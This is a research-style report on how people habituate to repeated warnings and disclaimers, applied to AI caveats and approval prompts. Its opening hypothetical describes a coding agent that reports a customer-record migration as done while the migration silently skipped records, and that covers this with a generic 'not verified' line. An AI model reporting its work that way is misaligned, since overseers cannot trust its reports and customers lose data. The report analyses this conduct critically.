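# Habituation to warnings and disclaimers, and what it means for AI caveats

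## What warnings, disclaimers and AI caveats are meant to do

A warning alerts people to a hazard so that they can avoid it. A disclaimer is a statement in which a speaker declines responsibility for something. AI systems now produce a lot of text that does some of both. Chatbots carry a standing notice that they can make mistakes, and AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, often add remarks about what they did not check. In this report, *caveat* means any statement by or about an AI system that its output may be wrong or unchecked. People tend to respond less to a warning they have seen many times, and regular users of AI see caveats constantly.

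Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to make twenty changes to a company's billing software. The agent writes a short report on each change and ends every report with "I have not verified this." The first nineteen changes work. In the twentieth report, the agent says its script copied all customer records into a new database, but the script skipped every customer whose address field was empty. The developer approves the change, and a week later the company deletes the old database.

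This raises the questions of whether the developer still takes in the sentence the twentieth time it appears, and whether the agent did its part by writing it. People often have a *duty to check*, an obligation to take reasonable steps to find out whether a claim is true before passing it on. *Discharge by disclosure* is the view that saying a claim is unchecked fulfils or removes that duty. On that view, the agent did nothing wrong in any of the twenty reports.

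The evidence on readers starts with theories of why repetition weakens a response. It then covers experiments with repeated warnings, records from browsers, apps and hospitals, decades of research on product labels, and finally studies of AI caveats. Legal cases on disclaimers follow, and the argument about duty comes last so that it can be tested against the evidence and the cases.

### The chain from noticing to successful action

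Safety researchers treat a warning as a message that must get through several stages of processing in the reader. Conzola and Wogalter (2001) organized the evidence on workplace warnings around one such model, the communication-human information processing model, which includes the receiver's attention, comprehension, beliefs and motivation. Cranor, in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, adapted the model to computer security and added a component for capability, because people sometimes can't do what a warning asks. In the adapted model, the reader must notice the warning, understand it, believe it, try to act on it, and succeed. Cranor notes that people skip or repeat steps, so the model works better as a checklist than as a description of how people think.

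The developer may not notice the caveat. By the twentieth report, its place and wording are familiar, and the developer looks at the parts that change. Cranor gives examples from web browsers. Some users had never noticed the padlock icon that marked an encrypted connection, and an eye-tracking study found that most participants did not look for it. A small icon is easier to miss than the last line of a report, so the developer probably notices the agent's first few caveats but may miss later ones.

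The caveat is harder to understand than its plain wording suggests. "This" could mean the whole change or only the final claim. "Verified" leaves open whether the agent ran no tests or ran some but never tried the script on real data. Cranor also separates understanding a warning from knowing what to do about it. That gap appeared in a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States, reported in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026). Some respondents wanted to know exactly how the companies expected them to double-check.

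A developer can also understand the caveat and not believe that it matters. After nineteen changes that worked, the developer starts to see "not verified" as a habit of speech. Some of the people surveyed by Kelley and colleagues said that they checked the answers at first but came to trust them with use. A caveat may even raise trust. Some participants in *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a study of disclaimers on AI-generated and other information, took the AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one said that it increased their confidence because the AI seemed aware of its limits. These individual remarks show that the reaction occurs, but not how common it is.

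Acting on a warning also takes time. Testing the script properly might take the developer an hour, and the point of using an agent was to save that hour. Kelley and colleagues found that 70% of respondents thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they check at least sometimes and 24% rarely or never. One reason people gave for not checking was that it defeats the purpose of a fast tool. People probably overstate their own diligence, so the true rate of checking may well be lower. If most people already know that AI makes mistakes, a notice that repeats this tells them little, and any good it does must come from getting them to act at the right moment. The usual measure of that is *adherence*, which means doing what a warning advises. The agent's sentence contains no advice, so it is hard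 to say what adherence to it would be.

Finally, suppose the developer does check. The existing tests all pass because none of them includes a customer without an address. *Verification* means checking a statement against something other than the statement itself, and a person can attempt it without succeeding. Cranor describes part of this problem using the design theorist Donald Norman's term "gulf of evaluation", where someone completes an action and cannot tell whether it worked. In the survey, 11% of those who answered said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues point out that this trigger misses any error that looks fine, so it would not prompt a check of the twentieth report, which looks fine.

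Approving it is *overreliance*, which means acting on an AI output that is wrong. A better target than just reducing overreliance is *appropriate reliance*, accepting the outputs that are right and rejecting those that are wrong, because a developer who rejected all twenty changes would avoid overreliance but lose nineteen good ones. Microsoft's *Hugging Chat*, a design example built around a chatbot's disclaimer from 2024, presents such a notice as a possible way to reduce overreliance. It adds that such measures can backfire, so designers should test them with real users.

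Repetition can do damage at several links, and the causes need separate names because they call for different remedies:

- *Habituation* is a weaker response to a stimulus because of its repetition, and not because of tiredness or dulled senses. The developer stops seeing the line.
- *Generalization of habituation* is the carry-over of habituation from one stimulus to another that resembles it. A developer used to skipping a chatbot's standing notice may skip the agent's sentence too, even on first meeting it.
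- *False-alarm learning*, the "cry wolf" effect, means learning to discount a warning because the harm it announces rarely follows. Nineteen working changes are nineteen lessons.
- *Rational neglect* means ignoring a warning because heeding it costs more than the reader expects it to save.

Somebody who knows only that the developer approved the twentieth change cannot tell which of these happened.

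### Protecting the reader and moving responsibility

A caveat can protect the person who reads it, but it can also move responsibility from the speaker to the reader, and companies often want both. One list in Google's chatbot help page, *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps*, contains the advice to "double-check its responses" and the statement "You are responsible for your use of code generated by Gemini Apps".

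The second job is most visible in contracts. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares fourteen policy documents that govern nine AI coding tools. Providers typically give users both the rights to the output and responsibility for whether it is correct and lawful. OpenAI requires users to "evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness for your use case", with human review where appropriate. Anthropic states in capital letters that use of its services is "solely at your own risk". Treude notes that products rarely show these obligations in their interfaces, and that developers may see the terms only when they create an account.

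A caveat can protect people only if they read it, but an unread one might still transfer responsibility, at least on paper. So a company can have a good reason to keep a notice that has stopped protecting anyone, and the presence of a notice is poor evidence that it works as protection. The agent's sentence could also serve either purpose. Identical wording at the end of every report is a poor way to protect the developer, but it will do if the aim is to make the developer responsible.

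Companies do give protective reasons for their notices. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told The Verge in August 2025 that OpenAI would keep advising users to double-check until its models were provably more reliable than human experts in every domain, according to New Kerala's *Use ChatGPT as second opinion, not primary source*. Under this cautious standard, the advice stays in place even in fields where the model already outperforms the experts, so users there will see it repeatedly alongside correct answers.

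Cranor reports that warnings specialists regard a warning as a last resort, for hazards that no feasible design can fully protect against. A coding agent can often do better than warn. It could have run the script on a copy of the database and counted the records. The argument about duty is over whether an agent may give a caveat in place of a check it could have run.

### The forms a caveat takes

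A *blanket notice* accompanies every output in the same form. Google's chatbot shows one at the bottom of the screen, "Gemini is AI and can make mistakes", which the personal blog 500 Yojanas recorded by August 2026 in a post titled *Gemini Is AI and Can Make Mistakes*. A longer version from 2024, copied in mvark's *AI Disclaimers* (2024), said that Gemini may display inaccurate information, "including about people, so double-check its responses". mvark also copied ChatGPT's notice, "can make mistakes. Check important info." The wording of Gemini's notice evidently varies, since the version in BGR's *3 Uncomfortable Truths About Using Google Gemini* keeps the instruction to double-check. That instruction may be the part worth keeping. When Kelley and colleagues had respondents mark phrases they found helpful or unhelpful, "AI can make mistakes" drew 1.5 favorable marks for each unfavorable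 one, and "Verify the results" drew 4. These marks measure what people like to read, which may be very different from what they do.

Some makers of workplace software already discourage blanket notices. Moveworks' *AI Disclaimers*, a product documentation page, describes an optional message under every reply from the company's assistant and recommends avoiding it or making it as short as possible. Guidewire supplies a default text ("AI can make mistakes. Verify important information and double check responses.") but tells designers to leave it out where there is no genuine uncertainty to communicate.

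A *specific flag* marks one statement or result as uncertain or unchecked. Google documented a version for Gemini in 2024. Users could press a button to run the statements in an answer through Google's search engine, and Google colored them green where it found similar content and orange where it found content that seemed to differ. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, flags individual commands. In its Manual mode, according to Anthropic's November 2026 documentation, it "asks before running a Bash command it can't fully analyze" (Bash is a language for typed instructions to a computer). Ordinary chatbot answers often lack such flags. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that Claude can state incorrect information confidently without signaling that the user should check it.

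The agent in the opening case attached its sentence to individual results, so it looks like a specific flag, but it works as a blanket notice because it appears on every result. If the agent always writes the sentence, whether or not a report contains a serious error, then reading it doesn't change the odds of an error in that report. The developer learns that nobody checked any of the twenty changes, which is useful, but gets no help in picking out the twentieth.

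Caveats also differ in how hard they are to ignore. Cranor places security messages on a scale from passive to active. Passive text leaves the user free to carry on, while a dialog at the active extreme blocks the user until they answer it. Microsoft 365's Copilot Chat has a passive caveat, quoted by Windows Latest (2025) as "AI-generated content may be incorrect". Microsoft (2025) told administrators that some users found the line too distracting and others too subtle. Windows Latest reported a plan to hide it by default, but a later version of Microsoft's announcement (2025) offered administrators bold text and a custom link. In early 2026, Topedia's *Extend the AI disclaimer in Copilot Chat* still described a small disclaimer in all chats.

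Claude Code's Manual mode uses blocking prompts. The tool stops before it edits files or runs most commands, and the user has to approve or refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are presumably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence that users ignore the prompts. Better evidence comes from a test with 1,053 paid testers, in which the prompt displayed one clearly dangerous command partway through each session. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, so having to answer the prompt did not make most of them read it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Habituation would produce that decline, but so would tiredness, and the testers were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also published the figures to support replacing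 the prompts with an automated check, which became the default on most of its plans in August 2026.

Caveats also differ in who writes them. Companies write some in advance, such as OpenAI's advice in *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* to "Use ChatGPT as a first draft, not a final source." The model composes others during a conversation. ChatGPT's statement "You should not treat me like an inherently reliable authority" gave Pima Post's *ChatGPT Warns* (2026) its headline. In June 2026 Gemini told the journalist David Horovitz to ask explicitly for a live search whenever he wanted data, and to treat its "off-the-cuff" answers as a risk if it could not produce a source. In *Seeking information, finding hallucination and fabrication*, Horovitz objected at once to having to ask, understandably, since the caveat made verification his job. The distinction between company and model caveats isn't always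 clear, because companies also instruct their models about what to say. In its published standing instructions for Claude, Anthropic states that product details may have changed and tells the model to refer people to the company's website for anything the instructions don't cover.

Who writes a caveat matters because a company writing in advance cannot know what happened in a particular task. The agent has a record of which commands it ran. It could have ended the twentieth report with "I did not test this on customers with an empty address field", and the developer would have known what to check.

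## Why a repeated caveat might stop working

A rat that hears the same loud noise again and again startles less each time. Psychologists have studied declines like this since the early twentieth century and largely agree on what they look like, but *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* (Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues, 2019) points out that they agree much less on the cause. The remedy for an ignored caveat depends on that cause. New wording may help if the developer has stopped seeing the agent's sentence, but it will do little if the developer has learned that unverified changes usually work.

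### How repetition weakens a response

Groves and Thompson (1970), in *Habituation*, proposed that a repeated stimulus starts two independent processes in the nervous system, one that weakens the response and another, sensitization, that strengthens it. The observed behavior is the net result. A lecture outline, *Dual Process Theory (Groves and Thompson)*, describes the weakening as specific to the path between one stimulus and one response, and sensitization as a general state of arousal. A response can therefore rise over the first few repetitions and then fall. Turatto, in *Habituation (of attentional capture) is not what you think it is*, explains the weakening in this theory at the level of nerve cells, whose connections pass on less of the signal with each repetition and regain strength during a pause. On this account, a developer who lost data last week would react more strongly to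 every caveat for a while, even a trivial one, but after nineteen uneventful reports, little arousal would remain to offset the weakening.

The Russian physiologist Evgeni Sokolov had already proposed a different mechanism that fits reading better. He studied the orienting reflex, a turn of attention toward something new that comes with bodily changes such as a slower heartbeat. In his account, the brain builds a model of a stimulus from its past occurrences and compares what the model predicts with what arrives. The reflex is suppressed when the two match and returns when they don't. In an encyclopedia entry, *Orienting Reflex Habituation*, Sokolov adds that the reflex grows with the size of the mismatch, and that the comparison covers meaning as well as physical features.

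Yaremko, Blair and Leckart (1970), in *The orienting reflex to changes in a conceptual stimulus dimension*, tested how people respond to a change in meaning. They showed 48 people ten numbers in order and then a number that was either one or eleven places out of order. The skin's electrical response, part of the orienting reflex, depended mainly on the size of the jump, not its direction. An agent that switches from "I have not verified this" to "I did not test this on customers with an empty address field" creates a similar mismatch with what the developer expects. But the developer has to read enough of the new sentence to notice that its meaning has changed, whereas the people in the laboratory presumably had little to look at besides the numbers.

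Expectation may matter more than the number of repetitions. In experiments that Turatto describes, people did a visual task while irrelevant flashes appeared on the screen. They learned to ignore the flashes better when the flashes appeared on a larger share of trials, even when the total number of flashes was the same. Turatto argues that this conflicts with Groves and Thompson's theory, in which only the number of stimulations should matter. If the result carries over from flashes to sentences, a caveat under every answer is the worst case, because the reader can predict it perfectly. A caveat on one answer in eight should hold attention better, even for someone who has seen hundreds of them.

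The psychologist Allan Wagner brought the setting into the account. In his theory, a stimulus produces a weaker response if it is already in short-term memory, either because it occurred a moment ago or because a familiar place brings it to mind. Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues simulated the short-term part with made-up but instructive numbers:

1. A brief stimulus activates 80% of the elements that represent it in memory.
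2. In each later moment, 10% of the active elements drop into a resting state, where the stimulus cannot reactivate them.
3. In each moment, 2% of the resting elements become available again.

When the stimulus returns after 32 moments, many elements are still resting, and activity peaks at about half its original level. By moment 250, almost all of them are available again. This short-term effect is gone by the next day, but the familiar setting can still keep the response low. A new setting should then restore it. Turatto reports that flashes people had learned to ignore fully distracted them again when the background image changed. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviews other evidence that habituation can depend on context. So a developer who has stopped noticing a caveat in a coding tool might notice the same words in a tax program.

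Researchers usually identify habituation by ten features, in a list that Rankin and colleagues revised in 2009 and Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues quote. If a repeated stimulus stops for a while, the response to it recovers at least partly. Over several rounds of repetition and rest, the response falls faster or further each time. Frequent stimuli and weak stimuli both produce quicker or deeper declines, while very intense ones may produce none. A small line of text under every chatbot answer is both frequent and weak. Repetition can also have effects after the response has stopped falling, such as delaying recovery, so a year of ignoring a notice may be harder to undo than a week.

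Another feature on the list is that the decline is partly specific to the stimulus that caused it. Researchers measure how far it generalizes by presenting a new stimulus and comparing the two responses. Generalization is a problem for caveats because a flag has to look enough like other warnings for people to recognize it, but that resemblance also makes them more likely to skip it. A new stimulus can also revive the response to the old one, which is called dishabituation, but this effect fades as the new stimulus becomes familiar. Rotating among four phrasings may therefore restore only a limited amount of attention.

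Recovery after a change also helps to separate habituation from tiredness, because a tired person responds weakly even to something new. Either could have caused the falling refusal rate in Anthropic's test of approval prompts. If the company had changed the look of the prompt after fifty repetitions, a jump in refusals would have pointed to habituation.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, used these ideas to predict how people respond to repeated computer warnings. They expected attention to recover partly overnight, because people forget, but to recover less each day, because every exposure makes the mental model of the warning more stable. They also expected a warning that keeps changing its appearance to leave a weaker model and so hold attention longer. They credit Groves and Thompson with the idea that people compare a stimulus with a mental model,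 but the idea is Sokolov's. Their experiments supported several of these predictions but gave no evidence that attention to changing warnings recovers more overnight.

All this may not apply to sentences, because much of the list rests on simple responses such as a rat's startle or the bending of a cat's leg, and reading is partly a choice. Turatto cites a model in which people habituate unless they deliberately attend to the stimulus. Sokolov notes that a habituated reflex returns when someone announces that the stimulus is now a target. For example, a developer whose manager asks for a weekly list of unverified changes has a reason to keep reading the agent's last line.

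### False alarms and the cost of listening

People may also respond less because the harm they are warned about rarely comes. A study of Australian magpies, *The association between evidence of a predator threat and responsiveness to alarm calls*, comes close to separating this false-alarm learning from the effect of repetition. The researchers played eight alarm calls to the birds, either with a snake present or without one. Without a snake, the share of time the birds spent vigilant fell from 59% after the first call to 9% after the eighth. With a snake, it fell from 72% to 56%, a drop too small to count as a clear difference. Both groups heard the same number of calls, so repetition alone can't explain the gap. However, the snake might have kept the birds alert through sensitization, whatever they had learned about the calls.

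Alarm designers often deliberately choose settings that can lead to false-alarm learning. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes a "fail-safe approach" in which designers set the threshold very low so that the alarm misses few dangerous events. Most alarms then turn out to be false, and operators may come to trust them less, react more slowly and respond less often. A blanket notice is the extreme case of this approach because it appears on every answer, correct or not.

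The evidence is less clear on how much false alarms reduce the response. A study of drivers' reactions to road hazards, *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, found that participants ignored both more and less reliable warning sounds. Some earlier simulator studies it reviews found less compliance with systems prone to false alarms, but others found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates.

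Unlike alarms, caveats can be true every time. The agent's caveat was accurate in all nineteen reports on changes that worked, but the developer could still take it less seriously as they learned that unverified changes tend to be fine.

Rational neglect doesn't require the reader to be bored or to have learned from experience. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, a paper from Microsoft Research, argued that computer users were right to ignore most security advice because following it cost more than it saved. He proposed that advice does more harm than good unless

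ΔCost < Δp × H,

where ΔCost is the added effort, Δp is the reduction in the chance of harm, and H is the size of the harm. His main example was phishing, in which criminals imitate a trusted website to steal passwords. He used an estimate that it caught 0.37% of users a year and supposed that each victim lost 10 hours. That comes to about 2.2 minutes per user per year. Inspecting web addresses for one minute a day would cost each user 365 minutes, or 164 times as much as the problem it was meant to solve.

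Herley applied the same reasoning to browser warnings about certificates, the files websites use to prove their identity. As far as he could tell, practically all the warnings users saw were false alarms, mostly from legitimate sites with expired or mismatched certificates. He complained that security experts describe the worst case while users experience the average one. If one user in 300 suffers a harm each year, the harm to that user is 300 times the average across all users.

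Herley's arithmetic is persuasive, but it doesn't show what users are thinking. He writes that they make an implicit calculation, and he treats their behavior as its result. But a habituated user who never noticed the warning would behave the same way and save the same time. Herley also concedes that there was barely any data on how often most attacks occurred, so it's hard to say that users had estimated their frequency well.

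### Telling the explanations apart

The three explanations predict different results when someone changes the caveat. In the table, a caveat becomes "more accurate" when a larger share of the statements that carry it are wrong.

| Explanation | The wording varies | The caveat disappears for a while | The caveat becomes more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Response recovers, more so after a bigger change, then declines again as the variants become familiar | Response recovers partly, then falls faster than before | No direct effect, though a rarer caveat should hold attention better |
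| False-alarm learning | Little effect if readers recognize the same source and message | Little recovery, except through forgetting | Response rises gradually as readers see more of the flagged statements turn out wrong |
| Rational neglect | No effect unless the new words carry useful information or make checking easier | No effect | Response rises once readers know of the improvement, provided that checking now pays |

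The last column is the hardest to test. A more accurate caveat usually appears on fewer statements, so if readers responded to it more strongly, the result would fit all three explanations. A fair experiment would keep the number of caveats fixed and change only which statements have them. The wording column poses a similar problem, because "I did not test empty addresses" differs from "I have not verified this" in both appearance and information.

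Recovery after a rest is weaker evidence than the table suggests. Gershman (2024), in *Habituation as optimal filtering*, models habituation itself as sensible learning. An organism receives noisy signals and estimates whether the state of the world is dangerous. Its response equals the probability that the state lies above a danger threshold:

response = Φ((x̂ − ψ) / σ).

Here x̂ is the current estimate, ψ the threshold, σ the uncertainty about the estimate, and Φ the function that turns the result into a probability. Repeated mild signals keep x̂ below ψ and shrink σ, so the probability of danger falls. σ grows during a pause, and the response returns. The model reproduces most of the standard features, including a faster decline the second time.

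If Gershman is right, habituation and false-alarm learning overlap, since both involve learning that a signal is harmless. Recovery after a pause also makes sense for a careful learner, because the world may have changed. Companies replace AI models every few months, so a developer who reads the caveats again after a long break may reasonably be checking how the new model performs.

### When a caveat is worth heeding

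Herley recommended aiming advice at the people most at risk, and a specific flag does the same for statements. The gain is easy to calculate. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 statements and 50 are wrong. Checking one takes 2 minutes and catches 80% of errors. An error that gets through costs the reader 30 minutes. If a statement has probability *p* of being wrong, a check saves *p* × 0.8 × 30 minutes on average, so it pays only when

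*p* > 2 / (0.8 × 30) = 8.3%.

With a blanket notice, every statement still has a 5% chance of being wrong. A reader who checked them all would spend 2,000 minutes to save 1,200. It is therefore rational to ignore the notice, even though it is true and there are 50 errors to find.

Now suppose a specific flag appears on 70% of the wrong statements and 10% of the right ones. It marks 35 wrong statements and 95 right ones, so 27% of the 130 flagged statements are wrong, more than three times the threshold. Checking them takes 260 minutes and catches 28 errors, which saves the reader 840 minutes, a net saving of 580. The 870 unflagged statements include 15 errors, a rate of only 1.7%, so checking them isn't worthwhile.

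The flag can lose its value even if the system misses no more errors than before. If the system flags more correct statements as a precaution, the share of flagged statements that are wrong falls. It reaches 8.3% when the system flags about 41% of the correct statements. The system then flags roughly 420 of the 1,000 statements, and a reader gains nothing by checking them.

A more accurate AI can have the same effect. If only 10 of the 1,000 statements are wrong and the flag still catches 70% of wrong statements and 10% of right ones, it marks 7 wrong statements and 99 right ones. Only 6.6% of the flagged statements are wrong, so checking them is no longer worth the time. Developers have to keep reducing false alarms as the model improves, or readers will have good reason to ignore the flag. Faster checks also help. If a check takes one minute, the threshold in the original example drops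 to 4.2%, and even the blanket notice becomes worth obeying.

### What the calculation leaves out

The example assumes that every error wastes the same amount of time, but real errors vary enormously. Suppose 49 of the 50 errors waste 30 minutes each, but one wastes 3,000 because it deletes customer records. The average loss per error rises to about 89 minutes. Checking all 1,000 statements now saves 3,576 minutes on average for 2,000 minutes of work, so ignoring the blanket notice would be a mistake. This is consistent with Herley's point about worst cases, because the average still weights a rare disaster by how often it happens, but one large loss can outweigh all the others combined. A reader would do better still by checking only the statements that could lead to a disaster, and a flag could help by including the possible damage as well as the doubt.

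Ignoring a caveat can also be rational for the reader but bad overall, because the harm may fall on someone else. Herley thought it rational for users to neglect advice partly because banks usually refunded stolen money. A developer who skips a check saves an hour, but customers bear much of the loss if their records disappear.

The calculation also assumes that readers know the probabilities, but they mostly have to learn them from experience, which can mislead them. With the original flag, and checks that miss a fifth of errors, about three readers in ten would find nothing wrong in the first five flagged statements they checked. Readers who don't check also never discover some of the errors they accept. Someone who eventually noticed only a quarter of the errors among the 130 flagged statements would see an error rate of about 7% and wrongly conclude that the flag wasn't worth heeding.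 False-alarm learning can therefore go too far, because readers experience an unnoticed error as another false alarm.

Finally, a reader has to notice the flag before weighing it. Vance and colleagues scanned the brains of people who saw warnings repeatedly over a working week, and found that activity in areas that process vision declined strongly. They infer that people may fail to notice that a warning is new, rather than seeing it and deciding to carry on. The scans can't show exactly what someone noticed. But if the inference is right, making flags more accurate won't be enough to win back habituated readers, because they won't notice the improvement. In the worked example, a reader who overlooks half of the flags loses half of the 580 minutes.

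This makes blanket notices more harmful than the arithmetic implies. Ignoring a blanket notice may be sensible, but the habit can spread to specific flags that look like it. Herley saw the same danger in security advice: "When we exaggerate all dangers we simply train users to ignore us." If a company shows a notice under every answer for two years and then introduces a good flag in the same small type, many of its users may never notice the flag.

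## Experiments that repeat a warning and measure the response

Early studies of computer warnings mostly couldn't tell habituation from other reasons for ignoring a warning. Vance and colleagues list eleven studies published between 2007 and 2016, and seven of them only inferred habituation, for example because people who ignored a warning also remembered seeing it before. In one of the seven, 81% of participants ignored a warning about a download, and 56% of those people blamed their daily exposure to warnings. But people often don't know why they overlooked something, so showing them a warning many times and measuring how their response changes is more informative.

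### How quickly people stop looking

Attention to a warning starts to fall almost at once. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through blood flow. Activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that. *Your Memory is Working Against You* (Anderson, Jenkins and colleagues, 2016) found a similar pattern in eye movements. People scrutinize a familiar image less than a new one, and they scrutinized warnings less after only a few exposures.

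People may habituate more to warnings than to other things on a screen. The review *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) reports that, in brain-scan research, responses to security warnings fell more than responses to ordinary software. This may be because warnings look alike, so each one habituates people to the next.

To find designs that would hold attention longer, the same research group, Anderson, Vance and colleagues, tested twelve ways of changing a warning's appearance in *From Warning to Wallpaper*, showing the warnings to people in a brain scanner. The four that worked best were adding a symbol, turning the background red, making the warning jiggle, and making it zoom in. The researchers call a warning that keeps changing like this "polymorphic". But the experiment took a single session, so it couldn't show whether people would also get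 used to the changes, or whether a night's rest would restore their attention to an ordinary warning.

Vance and colleagues scanned 15 people at the same time of day on five consecutive days. Each day they showed 40 security warnings, four times each. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the other half rotated through four variations. The researchers mixed in pictures of ordinary software, including 20 new ones a day, to separate habituation from tiredness. An eye tracker counted fixations, the points where a person's gaze came to rest.

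People made an average of 9.1 fixations per warning on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. The researchers' estimates imply that people made about 0.76 fewer fixations on a warning at its fourth showing on a given day than at its first. The count rose by about 0.37 overnight, recovering roughly half of the day's decline. This recovery seemed to shrink as the week went on, but the evidence for this was borderline in the eye-tracking data and absent from the statistical test on the brain scans.

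Changing the warnings' appearance slowed the decline in fixations but did not stop it. Within a day, fixations fell about a third more slowly on the changing warnings than on the others, while over the whole week they fell only about a fifth more slowly. These figures come from separate statistical models, so they are only roughly comparable, but the difference fits the theory that people also habituate to variety.

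Participants had to rate the severity of every warning by pressing a button, so they had a reason to look, but their attention still fell. Fewer fixations may partly reflect memory, though, since someone who has already rated a picture three times needs less time to rate it again. Vance and colleagues similarly note that a person might look less at a warning and still respond safely, because they recognize it and have already decided what to do.

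### Three weeks on people's own phones

The researchers therefore ran a second experiment to see whether people would also stop obeying warnings. They built an Android app store and asked students to use it on their own phones for three weeks. Each weekday, a student picked three apps from a list of ten, installed them and ranked them. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested.

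The researchers told students to reject any app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time, or sell their web-browsing data. Students had to pass a quiz on these rules. The researchers also told them they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps. To make the danger seem real, the researchers pretended to have no connection to the store and to be unable to vouch for its apps.

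The analysis covers 102 students, of whom 55 saw a warning that always looked the same and 47 saw one that looked different each time. They saw an average of 4.7 warnings per weekday. Both groups began by refusing 87% of the risky apps. By the end, that rate had fallen to 55% with the unchanging warning and 76% with the changing one.

In the researchers' model, each additional warning cut the odds of a refusal by about 2.7% in the first group and 1.2% in the second. One more warning made almost no difference, but the average student saw 71. The odds of refusing a risky app were roughly twice as high after a day or more without warnings, although this estimate is imprecise.

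The "unchanging" warning always looked the same, but its list of permissions differed from app to app, and 37% of the warnings listed something forbidden. It was closer to a specific flag than to a blanket notice, and it showed students exactly what was wrong. Yet it lost much of its effect in three weeks. Users could therefore still habituate if an AI company replaced its standing notice with flags for specific problems but made every flag look the same.

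Habituation may not be the whole explanation. Vance and colleagues acknowledge that students may have learned to disregard the warnings because the risky apps they installed did them no harm, which would be false-alarm learning. They reply that adherence held up much better in one group than in the other, although both had the same harmless experience, and that the brain scans also suggest habituation.

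This is a good reply about the 21-point gap between the groups, because a new color scheme doesn't make an app any more likely to delete someone's photos. But it doesn't explain why adherence fell by 11 points among students whose warnings kept changing. They may have become used to the changes, learned that nothing bad happened, or lost interest in a daily chore. In a survey at the end, students still rated the risky permissions 6.0 out of 7 for concern, against 2.0 for the safe ones. So they hadn't forgotten which permissions were dangerous, though they may have stopped expecting this store to cause trouble.

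It's also unclear how long the advantage of changing warnings would last. The researchers made 16 versions and switched each student to a different set of four every four days. A company would have to do something similar for years. Half of the versions were animated, and animation may help partly by briefly delaying the click, not just by making the warning novel.

### Making people handle the text

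Another approach is to make people do something with the important text before they can continue. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested several versions, including Swipe, where the user has to move the mouse across the text from left to right, and Type, where the user has to retype it.

The habituation experiment had 872 participants, recruited from an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person had five minutes to answer as many copies of a dialog as possible by clicking "Yes". A line in the dialog showed how many they had answered, which was of no use to them. After two and a half minutes, the line changed to "Press the No option below to finish this study early." The researchers measured how many people clicked "No" the first time they saw the new message.

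Only 14% of people who saw a plain dialog responded immediately when its message changed, and about six in ten never responded, even though the message switched to capital letters partway through. In a group that saw the plain dialog only 22 times before the change, the figure was 13%. The main group's extra repetitions apparently didn't reduce the response further, so most of the habituation must have happened within the first couple of dozen.

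Forced interaction worked far better. Swipe raised the share who responded at once to 58%, and Type raised it to 73%. Some of the increase may have come from irritation, because people who dislike swiping have more reason to try another button. The methods also slowed people down. The median first swipe took 37 seconds. Practice cut that to under five, but Swipe still added three or four seconds per dialog. At that rate, a developer who approves 100 commands a day would spend five to seven minutes swiping.

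A warning design that works the first time people see it can fail once they have seen it repeatedly. In another experiment, the same researchers asked people to review online games, and one website appeared to need new software. The installation dialog named the publisher as either Microsoft or "Miicr0s0ft". With a plain dialog, 63% installed the software from Microsoft and 61% installed it from the impostor. Printing the publisher's name in yellow on black, in line with standard guidance for warning labels, cut installations from the impostor to 39%, while 65% installed the software from Microsoft. People saw this dialog only once. In the habituation experiment, the same yellow-on-black design did no better than a plain dialog, with 15% responding. A company that tested a new AI caveat only on first-time users could easily overestimate how well it would work with repeated use.

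In the 2013 habituation experiment, everyone had seen the dialog many times before the message changed, so it couldn't measure how much attention people had lost. In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues added groups that saw the dialog only a few times. When nothing drew attention to the text, more repetition cut the share who responded to the new message to a third. Repetition caused no decline with the two methods that made people interact with the changed text.

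In *Replication* (2019), Busse, Fahl and colleagues repeated part of this experiment with the original software. The table gives the share of people who responded to the new message the first time it appeared. Each group had 87 to 114 people.

| Dialogs before the change | Plain dialog, 2014 | Swipe, 2014 | Plain dialog, 2019 | Swipe, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 58% | 28% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 58% | 22% | 44% |
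| 20 | 21% | 55% | 15% | 37% |

The 2014 drop from 47% to 21% is a decrease of slightly more than half. The threefold drop presumably includes another group, which clicked through dialogs for 150 seconds before the message changed.

Repetition didn't seem to weaken Swipe in 2014, but in the replication its success rate fell by about a third. After 20 exposures, it still did more than twice as well as the plain dialog. So forced interaction helps a lot, but the evidence that it resists habituation completely is weaker than it first seemed. Swiping can become a habit too. Type requires users to retype a sentence, which is hard to do without reading it, but Busse and colleagues didn't test Type, which participants in the earlier research had found annoying.

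Retyping gets people to read a warning, but they may still disregard it. In the Miicr0s0ft experiment, 31 of the 96 people who saw the impostor's dialog with Type typed out the fake name and installed the software. Afterwards, 23 of the 31 could pick the name from a list of publishers. In pilot tests, people who noticed the fake name but installed the software anyway often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. Similarly, a coding tool could make a developer type "not tested on empty addresses" before approving a change, and the developer might still assume that the automated tests cover that case.

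### What happens when ignoring a warning costs money

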